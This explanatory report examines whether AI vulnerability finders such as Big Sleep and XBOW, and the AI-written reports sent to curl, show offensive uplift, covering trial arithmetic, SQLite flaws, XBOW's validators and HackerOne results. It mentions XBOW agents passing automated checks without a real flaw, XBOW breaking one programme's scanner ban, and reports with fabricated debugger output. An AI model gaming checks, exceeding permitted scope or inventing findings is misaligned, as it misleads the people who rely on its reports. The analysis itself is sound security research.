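# Do AI vulnerability-discovery results like Big Sleep and XBOW show offensive uplift?

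## What uplift means and why a discovery does not measure it

Big Sleep and XBOW are AI systems that search software for security flaws. Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that an attacker could probably have exploited. In 2025 XBOW, built by a start-up of the same name, reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies. *The Road to Top 1* is the company's account of how it did so. That same year, the maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, were spending hours on AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

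On their own, the discoveries don't prove that AI now helps people break into computers, because there is no record of what the same people would have found without it. The curl reports don't prove the opposite either, since they include only what people chose to submit and leave out anyone who found a real flaw and kept quiet about it.

### From a suspicion to a fix

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended. Most bugs do not affect security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break the software's security. *Vulnerabilities* (NIST, 2022) quotes a definition in which exploiting the flaw "results in a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", meaning that someone reads data they should not see, changes data they should not touch, or knocks the system offline. An exploit is the code or procedure that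 an attacker uses to do this. A vulnerability can remain in a program for years without anyone writing an exploit for it.

People find vulnerabilities by reading code, by probing a running system, or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. A strange line of code or a crash only suggests a flaw. A careful finder then looks for a reproducer, a small input or program that triggers the flaw so that others can check it, and sends a report to the maintainers, who decide whether the flaw is real and affects security, then write and release a fix. Users are protected from the flaw once they install the new version, which may be much later.

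Many vulnerabilities also receive a CVE, which OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* describes as an entry in a public catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. A CVE is decent evidence that a flaw exists but no evidence that an attacker ever used it.

Some projects and companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities. Curl's bounty historically paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software. Checking the reports is the larger burden for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupies three or four members of a seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report, much of it spent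 before anyone knows whether the flaw is real.

### The arithmetic of uplift

Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what a person achieves, compared with the same kind of person without it. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run such studies or were running them. For a task that people either complete or fail, the calculation is a subtraction:

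uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Both rates have to come from people of similar skill doing the same task in the same amount of time. The measured uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

Suppose a trial, with invented numbers, gives people a week to find a vulnerability in some program. Without AI, 60% of experts and 2% of novices (people with little or no security training) succeed. With AI, 80% of experts and 10% of novices do. Experts gain more in percentage points, 20 compared with 8, but novices gain more relative to where they started, because their success rate rises fivefold while the experts' rises by a third.

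| Measure | Experts, 60% to 80% | Novices, 2% to 10% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 20 | 8 | Experts |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.33 | 5 | Novices |
| Ratio of odds (successes per failure) | 2.67 | 5.44 | Novices |
| Fall in the failure rate | 50% | 8% | Experts |

"AI helps experts most" and "AI helps novices most" are both accurate descriptions of this trial's results. Which one matters depends on the worry and on how many experts and novices are trying, which the trial does not measure. If 100 experts and 10,000 novices try, AI adds 20 successful experts and 800 successful novices. The 800 matter more if the worry is many ordinary attacks, and the 20 matter more if it is a few very good attackers reaching hard targets.

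Published trials have the same ambiguity. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, which is a gain of roughly 12 percentage points, or just under three and a half times the accuracy. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. All three figures describe the same result, so comparing the 4.16 with another trial's percentage-point gain is meaningless.

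Low success rates create a different problem, because a handful of people then decide the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI either cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

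The same trial's results look different if one counts completed steps instead of completed tasks. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. Vulnerability research also has steps, such as noticing suspicious code, building a reproducer, and writing an exploit. AI could help a good deal with the first and hardly at all with the others, and a trial that scores only finished exploits would then show no uplift.

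The comparison group should be chosen as carefully as the score. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limit the control group to basic internet search or tools without AI, while others allow human experts or alternative software. In security, this choice could change the measured uplift considerably. An expert without AI still has fuzzers, debuggers and years of experience. If a trial withheld those tools, its measured uplift would include work that they already do.

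"Novice" is also ambiguous, because a person can be new to security but very good at using AI models. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, and more for the same person after six months of practice. Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of criminals or spies.

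### Finding flaws, helping people, helping attackers

Discussions of Big Sleep and XBOW often merge three questions. Can an AI system find vulnerabilities? Does AI help a given person find them? Does finding them help attackers more than it helps defenders?

A confirmed discovery is good evidence that a system can find at least that sort of flaw. Big Sleep is an agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps with little human direction, and it found a real flaw in SQLite. To measure uplift, Google would also have needed equally skilled researchers to work on the same code for the same length of time without the agent, and then to count what each group found. Google Project Zero did try a fuzzer, which missed the flaw, but that test compared two tools, not researchers with and without the agent.

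HackerOne's leaderboard seems closer to the right comparison because people compete on it. According to TechSpot, it ranks participants by the number and severity of the vulnerabilities they find. But nobody matched XBOW with its human rivals on working hours, computing budget or staff. XBOW's first place doesn't show what its engineers would have found with ordinary tools, or what a novice would find with XBOW.

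If a system can find flaws by itself, anyone with access to it may be able to find them too, so there is some truth to the objection that capability sets a minimum for uplift. The objection becomes stronger as systems need less direction. But it assumes that people have access to the system and can get it to do all it is capable of. Results from Zhang and colleagues are evidence against the second assumption. On a molecular biology test, AI models working alone scored 0.492, while novices using powerful models scored 0.253, about half as high.

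People using AI can also outperform the AI alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. A system's own score is therefore sometimes only weak evidence of how much it will help people.

A trial of uplift would not settle whether finding flaws favours attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, cite both Big Sleep and XBOW as signs of growing capability, but argue that risk also depends on how often attackers would use a capability and how much harm would follow. Attackers adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them hit more targets, demands less skill or gets past defences. Their cautionary example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. AI models could write good phishing emails by 2023, yet the FBI's complaint centre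 recorded no notable rise in reported phishing that year, and writing the email may never have been the hard part. That evidence dates from early 2025 and offers little information about what attackers did afterwards, but the same reasoning applies to vulnerability discovery. If the bottleneck in an attack is getting into the target's network, making vulnerabilities easier to find changes less than one would think.

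Defenders have the same tools, so the effect of a discovery depends on who can act on it. SQLite's developers fixed Big Sleep's flaw the day they heard of it, before it had appeared in any official release, so attackers got nothing from it. Lohn (2025) argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that AI discovery improves security only if it does not also give attackers flaws that defenders cannot patch. There may be too many flaws for defenders to find them all. Some are difficult or impossible to patch, and some hardware fixes slow a machine so much that its owners prefer to leave the flaw unfixed. Lohn guesses that if AI makes undiscovered vulnerabilities plentiful, attackers will probably benefit more until AI can write provably secure software.

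Offensive uplift means uplift in carrying out attacks, which is narrower than uplift in finding vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability is a step in some attacks, but it is also the step that defenders most want to take before attackers do.

### Four hypotheses

One view is that AI helps experts most, because they know where to point a model and can tell when it is wrong, while novices gain little or lose ground. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a competition result that fits this view. Experienced teams with AI agents made sizeable gains over human-only teams, and less skilled teams did worse.

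The opposite view is that AI levels skill, because it gives novices what experts already have. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility, which they call "skill-levelling", in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial by the research institute RAND.

Whether a result looks like amplification or levelling can depend on the measure. In the invented trial above, the gap between experts and novices widens from 58 percentage points to 70, which looks like amplification. But experts start out 30 times as likely as novices to succeed and end up only 8 times as likely, which looks like levelling. Anyone claiming either effect needs to say which measure they used.

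A third possibility is that AI replaces skill. If a system does as well alone as it does with an expert operating it, the operator's training no longer matters, only whether they can get the system and pay to run it. XBOW describes its product as fully autonomous, though its staff reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. Testing this hypothesis requires a trial that compares AI working alone, people with AI, and people without it.

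Last, AI might mainly add noise by increasing the number of reports but not the number of real flaws found. Stenberg calls AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws "AI slop". LWN reported that he told an audience that roughly one in six reports to curl used to describe a real security flaw, and that the figure had dropped to one in 20 or 30. At one in 20, and with the checking times he gives, curl's team would spend between 30 and 240 hours checking reports for every real vulnerability.

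A falling confirmation rate (the share of reports that maintainers accept as real vulnerabilities) does not prove the noise hypothesis by itself. In another hypothetical case, if reports rise from 60 to 300 and real flaws from 10 to 12, the rate falls from 17% to 4% even though the finders are finding slightly more real flaws. Noise also depends on what people do with a model's output before they send it. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credits the company's results to validation, which means running a test to check that a suspected flaw is real. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes a talk in which he advises people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

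More than one of these hypotheses can be true, for different tasks or at different dates. In 2025, Lohn thought that AI was already speeding up experts but was too unreliable to give low-skilled people much uplift. He also expected that AI with an expert's abilities would let a wider range of people carry out advanced attacks, which amounts to amplification first and levelling later. Curl's experience also shows that findings can go out of date. In 2026, the false reports it received nearly stopped, and a flood of mostly accurate ones replaced them.

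## What Big Sleep and XBOW did

Project Zero's researchers started adapting language models to vulnerability research in mid-2023, and Glazunov and Brand (2024) describe their first system, Naptime, which later became Big Sleep. It gave a model four tools modelled on a human researcher's:

- A code browser shows the source of any function and the places that refer to it.
- A Python interpreter does calculations and builds complicated inputs.
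- A debugger runs the target program, pauses it at chosen points and shows its internal values. The team builds the program with AddressSanitizer, an add-on that detects improper uses of memory.
- A reporter lets the model declare success or give up. When the model declares success, separate software checks that the program really crashed.

The model reads code, guesses what might be wrong, writes an input to test the guess, runs it and tries again. Models were bad at pursuing several ideas in one run, so the team ran them repeatedly from scratch.

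These tools made a large difference. In one set of exercises from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, a model has to exploit a flaw in a small artificial program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on a single attempt with the benchmark's original prompt, which demanded an immediate answer with no reasoning, and 0.71 inside Naptime. Adding a sentence to the prompt that said to find and exploit a vulnerability also raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a weaker model, from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts.

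Glazunov and Brand still thought such tools had to improve substantially before they would affect researchers' daily work. Every exercise contained a vulnerability, but much of a real researcher's skill is knowing where to look.

### Variant analysis in SQLite

Variant analysis starts from a flaw that developers have already fixed and searches for similar ones they missed, which makes it easier to know where to look. Attackers do this too, and Google Project Zero chose the task partly because attackers kept exploiting variants of patched flaws.

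The team picked SQLite after Team Atlanta's AI system found a less serious flaw in it during a US government competition. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent the text of a change and the developers' description of it, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent raised the possibility that SQLite might now mishandle some search conditions. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that Google's copy of SQLite lacked, so the agent switched to generate_series, a built-in feature that produces lists of numbers. It then wrote a one-line query that crashed the program. The agent's explanation of the flaw was vague at first but became accurate after the crash.

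SQLite uses column number −1 to refer to a row's built-in identifier. The code behind generate_series did not allow for this, so it used −2 as a position in an array. In an ordinary build, the program would then write to memory just before the array and damage a pointer it was about to use. Google Project Zero judged this likely to be exploitable, but it published only evidence of a crash, not a working exploit.

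The researchers ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, for 150 CPU-hours, the equivalent of one processor core running for about six days, and it missed the flaw. Adding relevant keywords to its dictionary did not solve the problem. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because AFL is poorly suited to SQL, as SQLite rejects most randomly altered queries before running them. Two existing fuzzing set-ups had also missed the flaw, because one left out generate_series and the other contained an older version of the code.

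The team called its results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective. It didn't report the agent's computing costs or how many runs found nothing, so readers can't tell whether the agent was cheaper than such a fuzzer.

### A flaw that attackers already had

In July 2025, Google announced a second SQLite case. Walker (2025) wrote in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw "known only to threat actors", and that Google had stopped those actors before they could use it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

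A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group had found signs of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not tell which flaw it was. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, says that without the agent a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand.

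According to Google's advisory (reposted to a security mailing list by Coopersmith, 2025, in *SQLite*), the flaw arose because SQLite stored a column's position as a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767. A query that referred to more columns than that produced a negative position, so SQLite read and wrote memory outside the array.

Google has been inconsistent about who found it. Walker credits the Big Sleep agent, but the official record that Google filed, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The record fits better with the spokesperson's account, in which people had a lead and used the agent to follow it.

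They also disagree about how severe the flaw was. In the same record, Google scored it 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a Spanish catalogue entry, also lists a critical score of 9.8 on an older version of the scale. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates it "Important rather than Critical" because an attacker needs to be able to send SQLite complex queries. SQLite's developers make the same point about nearly every CVE in their software, saying that few applications let outsiders run arbitrary queries and that an attacker who can run them already has a serious way in. The flaw was therefore probably useful only as part of a longer attack.

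Google declined to identify the attackers or describe its clues, so outsiders cannot check how close the attack was. The US cybersecurity agency's assessment in the CVE record lists a proof of concept for the flaw and no active exploitation. That is consistent with Google's fix coming in time, but also with the attack never having been imminent.

According to Google, attackers found this flaw first, by unknown means, and AI then helped defenders find it too. The case is evidence that AI can help defenders who have good threat intelligence. It is only weak evidence about whether AI would have helped the attackers, although someone with a similar agent and a similar clue could presumably use them to find a flaw to exploit.

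### How XBOW searches and checks

Big Sleep reads source code, while XBOW mostly attacks running websites from outside, as a hired penetration tester would. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop (*Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*) that the company's staff are mainly experts in security, AI and large-scale computing.

HackerOne has hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so XBOW's staff first built a system to choose among them. They used language models and some manual work to turn each programme's rules into a list of permitted sites. This did not always work, and one programme expelled XBOW for breaking its ban on automatic scanners. Software then scored the sites on signals such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages, and compared text and screenshots to avoid attacking copies of the same site.

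For each search, a person gives the agent a web address and perhaps login details, and the agent tries to break in without further direction. De Moor said that if a task takes more than 100 attempts, engineers see it as a sign that the system needs adjusting.

The agent's claims then need checking. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explains why asking another model to check them is not enough. Suppose one suspected flaw in 10,000 is real and a checker is right 99% of the time. Out of 10,000 suspected flaws, it will probably confirm the real one but also about 100 false ones, so roughly 99% of the flaws it confirms will not exist.

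XBOW's answer is deterministic validation. The agent has to supply evidence, and ordinary code with no AI in it tests that evidence. The test depends on the type of flaw:

- In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. The agent supplies a link, and the validator opens it in an automated browser to see whether the code runs on the right site.
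- In SQL injection, an attacker slips commands to a site's database. The agent supplies two requests, one telling the database to wait one second and the other five, and the validator measures the difference.
- When the testers control the server, they can plant a random string where no outsider should be able to read it. If the agent produces the string, it has got in.

Agents sometimes passed the automated checks without finding a real flaw. One passed a check for cross-site scripting with a link that carried its own code, because the engineers had forgotten to check the link's type. Other false positives are harder to rule out. Some home storage devices deliberately let users read any file, so retrieving a planted string from one doesn't prove there is a vulnerability. Dolan-Gavitt also says some kinds of flaw are inherently hard to validate automatically, including errors in business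 logic, where each step works as designed but the sequence lets someone do what they shouldn't.

XBOW acknowledges that some of its validators use a language model, and de Moor put the false-positive rate between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. XBOW's staff reviewed findings before submission, but the company has not said how many they rejected, so its HackerOne results reflect the combined work of the system and its reviewers.

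Dolan-Gavitt also describes a separate search of open-source web applications, which produced 174 reports, 22 CVEs and a backlog of about 650 more issues. The hardest part to automate was tracking down the maintainers and sending them reports, which an attacker could skip.

### Twenty-eight minutes against 40 hours

Before entering HackerOne, XBOW hired five professional testers and compared them with its system on 104 new capture-the-flag challenges it had commissioned. Each challenge required retrieving a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. By the company's own figures, its system solved 85% of the challenges in 28 minutes. The best human tester, Federico Muttis, who has more than 20 years of experience, also solved 85%, and the next best solved 59%. Together, the five testers solved 87.5%.

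The 40 hours were the time XBOW allowed the testers, not a measurement of how long each solution took. XBOW did not report the computing cost of its 28-minute run. Muttis did better than XBOW on the hardest challenges, but *Mako* (2026), a paper on a later system, counts only eight hard ones among the 104, so one more solution raises the score on them by 12.5 percentage points. The test did not measure uplift, because none of the testers worked with XBOW.

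Later results on the same challenges are relevant to how much XBOW's specialists contributed. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, with GPT-5 and no special security tools. It solved 70 of the 104 challenges on each of two passes, and 81 on at least one. Each pass cost about $28. Adding security instructions to the prompt did not raise the score, but switching to newer models raised it substantially. Specialised systems could still add something, as *Benchmark results*, a later tool's own results page, reports 100 solved.

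By 2026, a general coding tool could do much of what had required a specialist system in 2024, at least on exercises that were certain to contain a flaw. XBOW had already published the exercises, so newer models may have learned from them. Dhakal and colleagues changed the hidden strings so that a model couldn't simply output a memorised answer, though it could still use a memorised method.

### A thousand reports

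XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports to HackerOne when it announced its first place in June 2025. Its breakdown by status adds up to slightly less:

| Status | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The programme had fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The programme had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it |
| Pending review | 125 | The programme had not reached a decision |
| New | 33 | The report had just arrived |
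| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The programme saw nothing it needed to fix, or its rules excluded the flaw |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report was invalid, and XBOW itself withdrew most of these |

Some copies of the announcement give 132 resolved reports instead of 130.

XBOW also wrote that programme owners had confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. Of the 886 reports with an outcome, programmes had accepted 433, or 49%. Most duplicates presumably described real flaws too, and including them raises the share to 72%. Both figures are far above curl's one in 20 or 30, though anyone could send curl a report.

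The duplicates are also the closest these figures come to a comparison with people. About a third of the reports that seem to have described real flaws were duplicates, so other participants had already found many of the same problems. It is unknown how many of the rest they would have found later.

For the 90 days before the announcement, XBOW counted 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity reports, so about a third were high or critical. But the total of 885 exceeds the number of resolved, triaged, new, pending and duplicate reports combined, so programmes must have closed some of these reports without accepting them.

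NYU, where Dolan-Gavitt is a professor, says that XBOW reported 285 vulnerabilities. NYU doesn't explain the number, which matches none of the company's categories. The figure may be from a different date, or may include only reports that counted towards the ranking. It can't be the total number of submissions, and the 1,060 can't be the number of confirmed vulnerabilities.

### What first place rewards

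The US leaderboard ranks participants by the reputation points they gain. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, an accepted report earns 7 points, and a bounty adds between 10 and 50 more, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. Three reports with bounties slightly below average therefore earn more points (66) than one report with an exceptionally large bounty (57). A participant loses no points for an informative report and avoids the 5-point penalty for an invalid one by withdrawing it.

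A participant can therefore reach first place by finding many ordinary flaws and submitting few invalid reports. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* describes a separate ranking for high and critical flaws, but XBOW's headline did not refer to that ranking. XBOW's score on the US board was nearly 25% higher than its closest human competitor's, according to TechSpot (2025).

XBOW made a second claim in August 2025, when Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had ranked first globally for the second quarter and that the company would stop pursuing the leaderboard. This ranking was separate from the US one in June. Waisman drew a larger conclusion from the global result, that AI could "perform at the highest level of security research".

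HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins disagreed. He told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He said XBOW's score of around 17, apparently on a scale from 1 to 50, reflected mostly low- and medium-severity flaws. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, called XBOW's findings "surface material". Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said such tools find flaws that are easy to test for and easy for software to confirm. Prins and Ellis both have a commercial interest in human bug hunters, but their criticism fits what Dolan-Gavitt says about the limits of validation.

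De Moor rejected this description and promised examples of more complex flaws. XBOW had already pointed to a previously unknown vulnerability that affected more than 2,000 machines running a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product. In summarity's thread *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, Dolan-Gavitt replied that the flaws were real and many were critical, but conceded that there were "definitely a lot" of cross-site scripting cases.

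A harsher critique, *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), comes from a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field. It puts XBOW's total bounties since February 2024 at under $40,000 and cites a colleague's estimate that cross-site scripting accounted for 90% of XBOW's score. It also says most of the reports went to programmes that do not pay. XBOW's own account partly supports this claim, since most of the triaged reports came from such programmes. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's earnings did not cover its running costs.

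According to the same critique, human freelancers still topped the rankings in early 2026. This is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because HackerOne had begun to list individuals separately from companies and AI-powered groups, a change Prins explains in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*. Other AI companies have since reported high places on the business rankings. FireCompass (2026) says its agents reached the top three in July 2026 for about $5,000 a month in computing costs, and Shinobi (2026) claims first place in August. Both companies are advertising their products, but the results suggest that XBOW's success was repeatable, perhaps at a modest price.

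### Where the expertise came from

In all these cases, specialists chose the target, built the tools and decided what counted as proof. Google's researchers selected the code changes in 2024 and had a lead on the flaw in 2025. XBOW's engineers ranked the websites, wrote the validators and reviewed the findings. The cases therefore fit the view that AI amplifies experts. They also fit partial automation, because the agents did much of the searching and XBOW ran its 104 challenges without human help. Neither company used a comparison group, so the size of any uplift is unknown.

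Neither company gave its system to novices. Novices may not need the expertise if experts have already built it into a tool. This is plausible for XBOW, which needs little more than a web address to start, and Codex's score shows that some of the specialised machinery later became unnecessary. But building a reliable system remained hard. PentesterLab (2026) recounts how Joseph Thacker and a colleague spent five months on an AI bug hunter. Most of the findings from their first version were false, which a novice might not have noticed. The later results were much better, with 77 of 126 findings accepted or still under review, 35 duplicates and 14 rejected.

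XBOW's results are closer to offensive capability than the crash Big Sleep produced in 2024. To pass a validator's check, XBOW's agent often has to carry out a harmless version of the attack, such as running code in a browser or reading a protected file. A criminal with the same system would have less left to do, but would still need a worthwhile target and a way to profit from the access.

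## What reached curl's maintainers and what attackers used

Curl's maintainers had to read whatever people sent them, while Google and XBOW chose which of their results to publish. The maintainers' experience is therefore better evidence of how people in general were using AI to look for vulnerabilities, at least in one heavily studied program.

### Invented flaws in 2025

In May 2025, curl received a report of a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. Brockmeier (2026) writes in *Open source security in spite of AI*, LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg, that the report looked legitimate and included a proof of concept, a description of the test set-up and debugger output. But the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report because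 he was still inexperienced with such reports.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that about 20% of the reports curl had received in 2025 by early July were AI slop. About 5% of those reports described genuine vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% in earlier years, and the rate later fell below 5%. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote. He estimated that each report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work, so those eight would have taken the team 12 to 96 hours, and some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

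The AI slop that Stenberg could identify explains little of the fall in the confirmation rate. Excluding it raises the rate only from 5 in 100 reports to 5 in 80, or from 5% to about 6%. Most of the remaining reports were wrong too. Stenberg called some of them "human slop", though he often suspected that AI had written those as well. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports.

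### Useful reports from skilled users

On August 11, 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability in curl. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) calls this the first accurate report he had received that seemed to have used AI, though he did not know how much of the work humans had done.

In September, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the maintainers more than 200 suspected problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI-powered code analyser. They made about 50 fixes from this list. Rogers then sent lists of 47 and 158 more, and Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI analyser, sent about 20. On October 17, Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that the team had worked through 809 issues from the two tools and confirmed and fixed about 15%, or roughly 120.

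This 15% is not comparable with curl's usual confirmation rate, because most of the problems were ordinary bugs. They were still real mistakes that other tools had missed, even though curl's developers ran several conventional analysers and a fuzzer continuously and fixed everything these flagged. One of the bugs, a memory leak, had been there for over a decade. Stenberg thinks the AI tools did better partly because they read all the source code without building the program. Conventional analysers need a build, and curl has so many configurations that they miss some of its code.

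The maintainers were still receiving slop that same month, so they were getting both good and bad AI-assisted reports about the same program. The difference must have come from the people, their tools or both. Rogers and Fort had security experience and specialised analysers. Many of the people sending slop presumably had neither. Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?* credits Rogers with using the scanners "the right way", but nobody tested whether novices would have done worse with ZeroPath.

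### Six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities

Curl stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, then back on March 1 without restoring the payments.

By April, Stenberg was writing in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, about three times the share in 2025. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities depends on both changes:

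growth in confirmed vulnerabilities = growth in reports × growth in confirmation rate = 2 × 3 = 6

The increase since 2024 is a little smaller. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, put the volume of reports in May at four to five times the 2024 level. The confirmation rate was about the same in both years, so confirmed vulnerabilities rose by about as much. The same figures imply that curl received fewer reports of real vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, because total reports slightly more than doubled while the confirmation rate fell by two thirds. The numbers are small, so the drop could be due to chance, but real findings clearly did not rise in proportion to reports in 2025.

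Curl's published CVEs are a rough check on this arithmetic. Stenberg counted 45 in 2026 by September 18. The October release added 24, and on December 5 he had 19 more ready for the next release, which would bring the year's total to 88. Curl's running totals imply that it published three or four between mid-July and the end of 2025. The increase is much more than sixfold, partly because some flaws reported in December 2025 were published in January, and partly because reports kept increasing. In October, curl received about ten reports a day over one weekend and the days after it.

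Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October false reports were "practically gone", and that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months. About 43% of reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug that the sender had mistaken for a vulnerability, and another 15% described a vulnerability, so well over half identified something wrong with curl. Stenberg says AI models, like human reporters, are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. But the models often produce good reproducers, which used to be difficult for reporters to write and now take "just a prompt or two".

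The accurate reports took hours to days each to handle, longer than the false ones, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest. In October they began asking people to post minor vulnerabilities in public, where more volunteers could help. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

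### Why the reports improved

Stenberg attributes the change to better tools. When someone on Mastodon asked what curl had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That isn't quite right, since curl had just ended its payments and switched platforms twice. But in an informal poll, maintainers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, and curl's policies can't explain the trend at those projects.

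The timing also favours his view, because good reports were increasing before curl stopped paying for them. In mid-December 2025, Stenberg was preparing to publish three vulnerabilities, all found by AI-powered tools, although two of that week's six reports were slop. Two weeks later he had five to publish, and he wrote that reporters almost always used AI.

Ending the payments is a more plausible explanation for the disappearance of slop, because people could no longer make money from a false report. The evidence is mixed. Early in February, Stenberg thought the change might make little difference. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the flow had "dried out substantially" by the end of the month, but Stenberg suspected that some people hadn't found the new reporting page on GitHub. After curl returned to HackerOne, the volume of reports recovered without the slop. However,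 reports can surge even when a project doesn't pay for them. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that their project had never paid for reports and had still seen a 600% increase.

The people sending reports may also have changed. Without a bounty, people hoping for quick money had little reason to write to curl, but security companies could still do so to show off their scanners. HackerOne's data showed no such surge at comparable projects in 2025, so the slop probably wasn't due only to the weakness of AI models. Something about curl, perhaps its fame or its bounty, probably attracted some of it.

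Better tools seem to be the main reason for the increase in accurate reports, and the end of payments probably helped to reduce the false ones. But nobody recorded the reporters' skill, so the 2026 figures could reflect novices doing what only experts used to do, or experts working faster. Stenberg says that different people now send detailed duplicate reports, apparently because they run the same tools. This suggests that the findings depend heavily on the tool, but two experts using the same tool could also send duplicates.

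### Scanning curl directly

People may discard any number of bad leads before they send a report. But when curl's maintainers receive the full results of a scan, they can at least count how many of the tool's claims were wrong. Three scans in 2026 allow this count.

The first scan used Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially released only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg describes the results in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Fort (2026) covers AISLE's August scan in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. In November, Stenberg reported on a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

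| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 3 false positives, 1 ordinary bug |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 by September 2 | Not given |
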